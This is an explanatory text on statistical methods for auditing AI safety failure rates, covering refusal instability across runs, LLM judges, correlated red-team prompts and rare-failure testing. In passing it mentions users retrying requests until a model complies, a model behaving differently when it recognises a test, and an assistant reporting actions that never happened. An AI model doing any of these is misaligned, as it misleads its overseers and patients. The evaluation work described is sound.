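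The old reasoning can also mislead when applied to purchased software. PCAOB considers such software especially suitable for benchmarking when the customer cannot alter the code. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet cannot alter the model, but the supplier can still update it. COSO lists such updates among the things that can make a system less reliable.

### Running the same prompt again

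The same model can give different answers to the same message. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in choosing each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt should get the same reply every time.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests and four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each. Every model received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests produced responses with different labels.

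Larsen also worked out how often a single run would have matched the majority label from all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, it matched for 92.5 per cent of the requests. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to 95.1 per cent, and ten runs raised it to 97.8 per cent. The temperature mattered a good deal. Here the comparison is with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature:

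| Temperature | One run matches the majority | Three runs match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The text varied between runs even at temperature zero. Llama produced the same words in all five runs for 73 per cent of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, did so for only 18 per cent. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the chips that run the models. Larsen didn't test larger models, which may vary more or less.

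Over a large set of requests, a mismatch on 7.5 per cent of them changes the estimated overall failure rate by less than 7.5 percentage points, because some requests look worse than usual on a single run and others look better, and these differences mostly cancel. One run per prompt is therefore a fair way to estimate the average failure rate, but a poor way to decide whether the assistant can be trusted with a particular message.

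Broadwater ran 90 risky prompts on four models, 100 times each at a temperature of zero and less often at higher temperatures. For three of the models, the failure rate hardly changed with temperature. For the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8 to about 3 per cent as the temperature rose, so a less consistent model is not necessarily less safe.

Broadwater concluded that testing each prompt only three times can miss failures. Gemma 3N, a small Google model, scored 0.978 out of 1 with three runs per prompt, but failed 19.5 per cent of the time over 100 runs of the same prompts. However, extra runs make an average steadier and don't tend to lower it. Even with half marks for some failures, a 19.5 per cent failure rate should give a score of about 0.88, so something else probably differed between the two tests. Extra runs can still expose prompts that fail occasionally. If a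 prompt fails 2 per cent of the time, three runs have a 6 per cent chance of showing a failure, compared with 87 per cent for 100 runs.

### Replies, conversations, tasks or days

The hospital's auditor could treat each reply as an item. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 monthly replies, or 1 per cent, are bad. If no conversation contains more than one bad reply, 500 conversations go wrong, or 5 per cent. If all five replies are bad in every conversation that goes wrong, only 100 conversations go wrong, or 1 per cent. The failure rate for replies is the same in both cases, so the board can't use it to work out how many patients have a problem.

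Some failures can't be detected from a single reply. A patient might mention a penicillin allergy in the first message and, in reply to the fourth, get a suggestion of amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. An auditor who reads only the last exchange would find the suggestion sensible and pass it.

Some failures don't show up even in the full conversation. The assistant may tell a patient that it has ordered a repeat prescription when the order never reached the pharmacy. To catch that, the auditor has to treat the completed task as the item and check the pharmacy's records.

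Treating a day of operation as the item suits failures that affect everyone at once, such as a broken link to the appointments system. However, collecting 59 clean days, the minimum for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, takes two months. A day is also useless as an item for ordinary mistakes, because with 500 bad replies a month, nearly every day would count as a failure.

If users can retry a request, a rate per answer understates what a determined user can get, so it makes more sense to count users or sessions. In 454 of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 runs. For half of those 454, Larsen estimated that someone repeating the request would need no more than about two tries on average to get the model to comply.

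Patients asking about their prescriptions mostly aren't trying to make the assistant fail, so the auditor treats each conversation as one item, including any booking or order the assistant made during it.

### What counts as a failure

The criterion for failure can matter more than the sample size. Broadwater's judge sorted 9,000 answers from each model into types, which makes it possible to count the same answers in three ways:

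| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, and answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of those, and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma looks about four times as bad as GPT-OSS on the first definition, eleven times as bad on the second and two and a half times as bad on the third. The comparison depends heavily on how the middle category is counted. Under Broadwater's instructions to the judge, a harmless academic answer to a harmful request counts as a failure if the model never explicitly refuses, though some people would call that answer a success.

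Larsen found something similar when reducing three labels to two. Across the four models, 24.9 per cent of requests changed label at least once. That share fell to 17.8 per cent when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent when it counted as refusal.

The hospital's auditor needs a criterion that two clinicians would apply in the same way. A conversation fails if the assistant gives advice that could cause harm or delay necessary care, does not pass an urgent message to a nurse, tells a patient something false about their record, or reports an action that never took place. A curt or unhelpful reply is not a failure. The auditor writes the criterion down before anyone reads a conversation, because people are tempted to loosen a definition after seeing the failures.

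### The mix of messages and where to find them

A failure rate also depends on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and circumstances that a system meets in real use. Suppose the assistant fails in 5 per cent of conversations about symptoms and 0.5 per cent of all others. If one conversation in ten is about symptoms, the overall failure rate is 0.95 per cent. If a flu outbreak raises that share to three in ten, the rate rises to 1.85 per cent. A test set split equally between the two kinds of conversation would give a rate of 2.75 per cent for the same assistant.

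The auditor needs a sampling frame that represents this mix. There are three obvious candidates, and each supports a different conclusion.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts that anyone can use. Larsen's requests came from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, which collect harmful requests such as how to make a bomb. Benchmarks are convenient for comparing models because every model gets the same prompts. A random sample from a benchmark supports a conclusion about the prompts in that benchmark. It supports a conclusion about patients' messages only if those messages resemble the prompts, and very few patients send a hospital requests like these.

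Usage logs record what patients wrote and what the assistant replied. A random sample from October's log supports a conclusion about October's logged conversations. The auditor doesn't need to rerun any of them, because the logged replies already include the randomness in the assistant's output. But the log leaves out patients who gave up on the app and telephoned instead, and perhaps conversations that the app lost when it crashed. If the supplier has since updated the model, the log also describes the old system. The auditor can send October's opening messages to the new version, but cannot replay whole conversations, because what a patient writes next depends on the previous reply.

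Purpose-built cases are messages written for the test. Clinicians could write several hundred about heart attacks, strokes and overdoses, far more than the hospital is likely to receive in a month. The results support a conclusion about the situations the clinicians included, but they don't show how often those situations arise or cover any that the clinicians did not think of. The conclusion also applies to real messages only if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

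None of these frames covers the following month, so an auditor who extends October's result to November relies on a judgement that the patients, the model and its instructions will stay much the same.

### Prompts that fail together

Writing test cases takes time, so people often write one and then reword it. Suppose the clinicians think of 300 emergencies and write each one in ten ways, giving 3,000 prompts. If the assistant fails to recognise a stroke in one wording, it will probably have trouble with some of the others too. The 3,000 prompts therefore contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones.

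Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the wordings pass and fail independently and 1 if all ten always give the same result. Suppose it is 0.3 and the assistant fails on 2 per cent of prompts overall. If one wording fails, each of the other nine has about a 31 per cent chance of failing, since 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.314.

For *n* prompts in groups of *m* with correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

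*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The effective sample size here is 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 811. If all 3,000 prompts pass, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate for independent prompts. With an effective sample size of 811, the bound is roughly 0.37 per cent.

Adding more wordings helps very little, so the clinicians would do better to add more emergencies. With 100 wordings of each emergency, they would have 30,000 prompts, which would give about as much information as 977 independent ones. The limit for 300 emergencies is 300 / 0.3, or 1,000 independent prompts, however many wordings they write.

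Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same issue. Broadwater treated runs as independent and warned that this may make estimates look more certain than they are. The 9,000 answers are plenty for a conclusion about those 90 prompts alone, but for a conclusion about risky prompts in general, a correlation of 0.3 within each prompt would make them only about as informative as 293 independent answers. If the hospital can collect only 1,000 test answers and wants to know an average rate, 1,000 different prompts are much better than 100 prompts with ten runs each, which would be about as informative as 270 independent answers at the same correlation. Repeated runs are the better choice for a claim about one critical message.

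The auditor can estimate the correlation from the test results by checking how often two wordings of the same case fail together. Conversations drawn at random from the log don't need this correction, even if some patients write every day, because the auditor draws each one separately. The correction would be needed if the auditor picked 20 patients and read everything they wrote.

### When a language model marks the answers

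Reading Larsen's 70,080 responses by hand would have cost too much, so a language model labelled them. Larsen used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both labelled the responses from two of the four models. They gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of 35,005 responses. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because most of the responses were refusals and two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71 per cent of the time.

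The judges' labels also differed on many of the complying answers, which matter most. The Claude judge labelled 2,915 answers as complying. The Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417 of these, or 49 per cent, and labelled 940 of the rest as refusals. The compliance rate was 8.3 per cent using the Claude judge's labels and 5.6 per cent using the Llama judge's.

If the auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the rate can be corrected. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge flags, *f* the share of good answers it flags by mistake, and *p* the true failure rate. The judge will flag a share *q* of all answers, where

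*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the Claude judge is taken as correct, the Llama judge has an *s* of 48.6 per cent and an *f* of 1.7 per cent. The corrected rate is (5.6 − 1.7) / (48.6 − 1.7), or 8.3 per cent. This has to match the Claude judge's rate because both error rates come from the same answers. An auditor would normally estimate the error rates from a smaller set that people had also labelled, and neither of Larsen's judges can replace those human labels. Broadwater's 100 hand-checked labels are a start, but even if all 100 were right, the judge could still be wrong up to 3 per cent of the time.

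When failures are rare, a small error in *f* can greatly change the corrected estimate. Suppose a judge flags 200 of the hospital's 10,000 conversations, or 2 per cent, and catches 80 per cent of real failures. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of good conversations, the true failure rate is about 1.3 per cent. If it wrongly flags 1.5 per cent, the true rate is about 0.6 per cent, roughly half as high.

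It is safer for clinicians to read all 200 flagged conversations and a random sample of the other 9,800. Suppose they confirm 80 failures among the flagged ones and find none in 300 of the others. The 300 clean conversations put an upper bound of 1 per cent, or 98 failures, on the unflagged pile. The month therefore has at least 80 failures and, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 178, or about 1.8 per cent. This doesn't require any assumption about the judge's error rates. (It does assume that the clinicians are right, and a checker who misses failures would need a larger sample.)

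Error rates measured on one system may not apply to another. Larsen's Claude judge sometimes gave different labels to two responses with exactly the same text. This happened in 0.4 per cent of such pairs from Llama and 3.6 per cent from Qwen 2.5. At a temperature of zero, Qwen's behaviour seemed to vary on 81 requests, but on at least 9 of them only the judge's labels varied.

### A good average with a bad group inside it

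Suppose someone read all 10,000 of October's conversations with patients and found 96 failures. That is 0.96 per cent, well within a tolerable rate of 2 per cent. But 400 of the conversations were in languages other than English, and these accounted for 48 of the failures. The assistant failed in 12 per cent of those conversations and 0.5 per cent of the rest.

Checking every conversation would reveal this only if somebody split the results by language. An ordinary random sample of 300 is even less likely to reveal it. The sample would contain about 12 conversations in other languages and would have a 23 per cent chance of including none of the 48 failures. One or two failures among the 12 would be easy to dismiss as bad luck.

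Larsen's results provide a real example of an uneven average. The model's answers to a request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. They were unstable for 89 per cent of the 112 requests about copyright, 22 per cent of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the groups are rough, but the differences are far too large to be explained by sorting errors. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many copyright requests the benchmarks happened to include.

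Urgent messages are a small group in which errors are particularly dangerous. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if 1 per cent of items are relevant, a guarantee that software misses no more than 0.5 per cent of all items still allows it to miss half of the relevant ones. If 100 of the hospital's 10,000 conversations are urgent, auditors could truthfully report that the assistant overlooked an urgent message in at most 0.5 per cent of conversations even if it overlooked 50 of the 100.

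The solution is stratified selection, with a separate limit for each group that matters. The auditor has to define the groups using information the hospital holds for every conversation, such as the language or the patient's age. The groups also have to be few, since each needs its own sample.

### The hospital's sampling plan

The auditor writes the plan before drawing any conversations.

| Decision | Hospital's choice |
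|---|---|
| Population | All conversations that patients began in October |
| Frame | The app's log, after comparing it with the server's own message count to find missing conversations |
| Unit | One conversation, with any booking or order made during it |
| Failure | Harmful advice, an urgent message not passed to a nurse, a false statement about the patient's record, or a reported action that never took place |
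| Checking | Two clinicians read each conversation separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Missing records | Count as failures |

Each conversation goes into the first group below that fits it. The clinicians read every conversation that mentions a symptom on the hospital's emergency list, for the same reason that auditors examine the largest debts individually. The samples for the other groups give 95 per cent confidence.

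| Group | Conversations | Number to read | Tolerable rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an emergency symptom | 300 | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Not in English | 400 | 93 | 5% | 1 |
| About a child | 800 | 93 | 5% | 1 |
| Everything else | 8,500 | 313 | 2% | 2 |

The total is 799 conversations, which would take each of the two clinicians about 133 hours at ten minutes per conversation. The assistant passes only if every group passes. A sampled group whose true failure rate is at its limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The emergency group has no sampling risk, because the clinicians read all of it. If the assistant failed 12 per cent of patients who wrote in other languages, that group, with its sample of 93, would pass about once in 10,000 audits.

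A plan that allowed no failures in the three sampled groups would need 267 readings from them instead of 499. But if the true failure rate in each group were 0.5 per cent, the assistant would pass all three about one time in four, compared with about two in three under the 499-reading plan.

The two small groups have a looser limit than everyone else, which is hard to justify except on cost. Holding them to 2 per cent would take roughly 300 more readings, and the board should knowingly decide whether to require them rather than leave that decision to the auditor.

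October's log contains few real emergencies, so the plan also uses the clinicians' 3,000 purpose-built prompts. The app records whether the assistant passed each one to a nurse, so ordinary software can mark the results without a judge. The auditor reports these results separately from the log's rates, as a finding about the 300 kinds of emergency on the list.

A language model reads the October conversations that the clinicians don't. A clinician reviews any conversation it flags and contacts the patient if necessary. The estimated rates exclude these conversations because the model did not pick them at random.

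The plan also states that its results expire if the supplier updates the model, or if the hospital changes the assistant's instructions or the records it can search. The auditor then has to draw a new sample.

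## Why rare failures need so many tests

The hospital's plan allows one bad conversation in fifty for most patients, and the clinicians can test that limit with 313 readings. Some failures need a far lower limit. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might allow at most one answer in a million to give instructions for a serious crime, and testing that limit takes millions of answers.

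### From one in twenty to one in a million

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about three divided by that rate in failure-free trials. This is known as the rule of three.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 50,000 | 50 million |
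| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 | 1 |

The chatbot's limit is 50,000 times lower than the 5 per cent limit for invoices, so showing that the chatbot meets it takes 50,000 times as many clean trials. Even after three million clean answers, the developer could not rule out 1,000 harmful answers in the next billion.

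The hospital would need 25 years to collect three million conversations. Reading them once, at ten minutes each, would take 500,000 hours.

It may make more sense to limit the number of failures than the rate. To rule out an average of more than *k* failures in *N* future uses, the developer needs about 3*N*/*k* trials without a failure. A developer that can accept at most ten harmful answers in a billion uses needs about 300 million such trials. If it can accept only one, it needs about three billion, which is three times the number of future uses.

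### The standard for flight software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the best-known safety requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it exactly has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is less extreme than it looks because an aircraft has many critical systems.

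That 10 per cent implies that the whole fleet will fly roughly 110 million hours in its lifetime. The rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, about 27 times as many.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such a test would last. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its first failure would come after ten billion hours on average. That is over 1.1 million years for one copy running continuously. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

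Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Whether a program contains a fault isn't random, but a fault causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. Inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside.

The billion-hour requirement formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Regulators rely mostly on how carefully the developer built and checked the software.

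Flight software may be extremely reliable, but this is difficult to show before the software is in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over years of use. For example, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### Fixing faults, adding backups and testing faster

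When a program fails, engineers usually fix the fault and carry on testing. A statistical model can then use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. This works for modest reliability targets. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. But the total testing time rose from 22 times the current estimate to 70 times.

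Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, roughly a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent after six fixes. For a flight system that handles ten inputs a second, the target was about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The model predicted that the program would reach that target after 23 fixes, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

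Backups look more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

Different versions of a program may not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every version, so one version's failure is a sign that the others may fail too.

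Testing can't easily show that versions fail independently, either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 in ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

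Faster testing helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing drop to 16 months. Flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, so their testing time doesn't drop unless the computer can run faster than real time.

By 2011, computers could do much more simulated testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and found that its basic message still held. They said they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems, though others had often quoted them as doing so. They argued that when simulation is plentiful, the doubts shift to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

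A large developer could generate three million answers from a language model fairly quickly, but another model would have to mark them. If the second model wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to read. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the developer would need six million clean results instead of three million.

### What to expect after a clean run

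Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that it has only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Let the program fail at a constant but unknown rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of *t* clean hours is then e^(−*λt*). Before the test, the observer treats every value of *λ* as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, high values have become less plausible, and each value gets a weight proportional to e^(−*λt*₀). The chance of *t* more clean hours is the weighted average of e^(−*λt*) over all values of *λ*:

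∫ e^(−*λ*(*t*₀ + *t*)) d*λ* / ∫ e^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half.

Almost the same formula applies to separate trials. After 1,000 clean conversations, the hospital would have a 91 per cent chance of 100 more clean ones, a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 more and a 10 per cent chance of 9,000 more. For a 50 per cent chance of a billion more clean hours, an observer would first have to see a billion.

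Someone who knows the program was carefully designed can start with more confidence. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, this confidence counts as *b* extra hours of clean running, and the chance becomes

(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours of testing without failure, an engineer must have started with a *b* of 999,000 to be 50% confident that it will run for another million. Almost all of that confidence comes from before the test, so it needs scientific evidence other than the test itself.

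Treating every failure rate as equally plausible is open to objection because it gives a lot of weight to absurdly high ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. In 2011 they wanted more attention paid to the possibility that a program contains no relevant fault at all. An engineer might reasonably give that a high probability for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system, but it is much harder to believe about a language model.

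### How far a driverless car must drive

Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million of them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are at least as safe. The zero-failure formula gives

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

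without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. One with half their death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Even one with a tenth of their rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered tests that allow for some deaths and injuries:

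| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show an improvement on human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figures in the last row are for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. For a 50 per cent chance, the figure for deaths falls to about 5 billion miles. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

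The distance is so large partly because a 20 per cent improvement is small. Showing that a car is far safer than a human driver would take much less driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving before selling the cars, and suggested simulations, other kinds of testing and pilot schemes.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was about 220 million three months earlier (Waymo blog, 2026), so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have needed more than two years to drive 50 million miles.

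The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure is adjusted upward because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

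For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent, which works out at about 3 crashes against 58. Three is a small number, so luck may have played a part. But even the 95 per cent upper bound on a count of three is 7.8, which is 87 per cent below the human figure. (This treats the human figure as exact, which it isn't.)

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing no deaths over that distance and a 21 per cent chance of causing no more than one. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries only as a combined figure, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

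Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles, but passing it would not prove much. The miles meet their test only if nobody died. The target also depends on the death rate used. RAND's later testimony to legislators gives a national rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for 2015, which lowers the target to 267 million. Waymo's taxis operate in cities, and its data leaves out freeways, so a national average for all roads is a poor comparison.

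"Without a death" also needs a definition. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's published comparisons include crashes in which its car is hit, whoever is at fault. That rule is safer for an auditor because people may be tempted to use arguments about fault to remove failures from the count. The human rate used for comparison must follow the same rule. A fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements but may cause only one death, so deaths per mile can't be compared directly with cars involved per mile.

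If Waymo's cars really are much safer, there may soon be clear evidence on deaths. Suppose Waymo's death rate is 80 per cent below the national one. It would then have an 87 per cent chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in 578 million miles, a distance it would reach around the end of 2027 at the current pace. If its death rate were only 20 per cent lower, the test would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at that pace.

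Waymo's figures also combine all the many versions of its software. The company correctly points out that separating them would reduce statistical power, but the combined record describes an average of past versions, and a new release could be worse. Waymo relies on a separate safety process to approve each release. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

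Waymo's record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument, because its cars drove these miles while carrying passengers on public streets. The evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries is very good, but much of it came after they were allowed to operate.

### Clean results on safety benchmarks

Developers of language models often report that a model gave no harmful answers on a set of test prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much such a result should change anyone's mind. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

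Suppose a regulator thinks a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and considers the two equally likely. The developer runs the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the benchmarks Larsen used, and gets no harmful answers. The chance of that result is 59.4 per cent (0.999⁵²⁰) at the higher rate and 77.1 per cent at the lower one.

The ratio of these two chances is the likelihood ratio, here 59.4 / 77.1, or 0.77. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The regulator started with odds of 1 to 1 on the higher rate, a probability of 50 per cent. After a clean run on 520 prompts, the odds are 0.77 to 1, a probability of 44 per cent.

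One harmful answer would have changed the regulator's estimate more. Such an answer is about twice as likely at the higher rate, but the 519 clean answers are slightly more likely at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio would therefore be about 2 × 0.77, or 1.54, and the probability of the higher rate would rise to 61 per cent.

The same calculation for other pairs of rates, where the lower rate is always half the higher one, gives these results:

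| Higher rate | Probability of the higher rate after no failures in 520 | Probability after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

In the top rows, a clean result is strong evidence, because a model that failed on 1 prompt in 100 would have failed about five times. A clean result provides almost no evidence in the bottom rows, though a single failure there still roughly doubles the odds that the higher failure rate is the true one.

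With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. If that rate is *p* and there are *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio is roughly e^(−*np*/2) for a clean result and 2e^(−*np*/2) for one failure. The evidence is equally strong when the product of the two ratios is 1, so 2e^(−*np*) = 1 and *p* = ln(2)/*n*, or 0.00133 for 520 prompts. Kaur concludes that above this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure.

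When the higher rate is above about 1 in 375, one failure in 520 tests favors the lower rate, just as a clean result does, because the higher rate would be expected to produce more failures (see the top two rows). A clean result outweighs a failure that favors the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. This calculation concerns average rates, whereas one reproducible example is enough to prove that the model can be made to produce a particular dangerous answer, however many other prompts were clean.

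Kaur then compared eight test suites with these requirements. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, but the largest suite has only 2,100. Comparing two models is harder still. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the other on 0.5 per cent, the suites have between a 15 and a 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

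These figures depend only on the number of prompts, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. A clean score on either suite would be little evidence about dangerous answers, even if the suite had a million prompts.

The stakes also affect how many checks are enough. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, this regulator should ask for a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure if the higher failure rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

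For much rarer harms, Kaur argues that no feasible benchmark can give useful assurance. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur assumes the limit of 100,000, which may be too low for a large developer with automatic marking. If running and marking a prompt cost one cent, three million prompts would cost $30,000. It would be harder to find that many prompts that differ enough from one another.

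### When the prompts are related

Kaur's calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur corrects for this in the same way as for the hospital's reworded emergencies. If the prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand harm then rises from 59 to 86 per cent.

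Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. With the same inputs, that model gives a 77 per cent chance of missing the harm. The shortcut overstates that chance here, while treating the prompts as independent understates it by a wide margin. If all 25 prompts in a family always passed or failed together, the chance of missing the harm would be 98 per cent.

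Developers rarely publish the information readers would need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The company tested 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a reply worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. But users receive replies, and the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 bad ones out of 1,640, so the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 per cent.

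The correction matters most for the rarest harms. Three million prompts in families of 25 represent only 120,000 separate ideas. If the prompts in each family always passed or failed together, a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times the developer's limit. The developer needs either far more separate ideas or a way to learn about rare failures without waiting for them to occur.

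## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

With plain sampling, it takes about three million clean answers to show that a chatbot gives instructions for a serious crime at most once in a million answers. Other methods need far fewer because each relies on an assumption, and the auditor has to judge whether that assumption holds.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The quickest way to find rare failures is to search for them. Suppose the chatbot's developer has a second model write prompts, keeps the ones that come closest to producing a harmful answer, and has the second model vary those. After 10,000 prompts, 500 have produced harmful answers.

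That is 5 per cent of the prompts tried, but the figure mostly reflects how good the search was. A better search would have raised it without any change in the chatbot. To estimate a failure rate from the 500 failures, the developer would need to know how often users send prompts like those, which the search does not measure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate.

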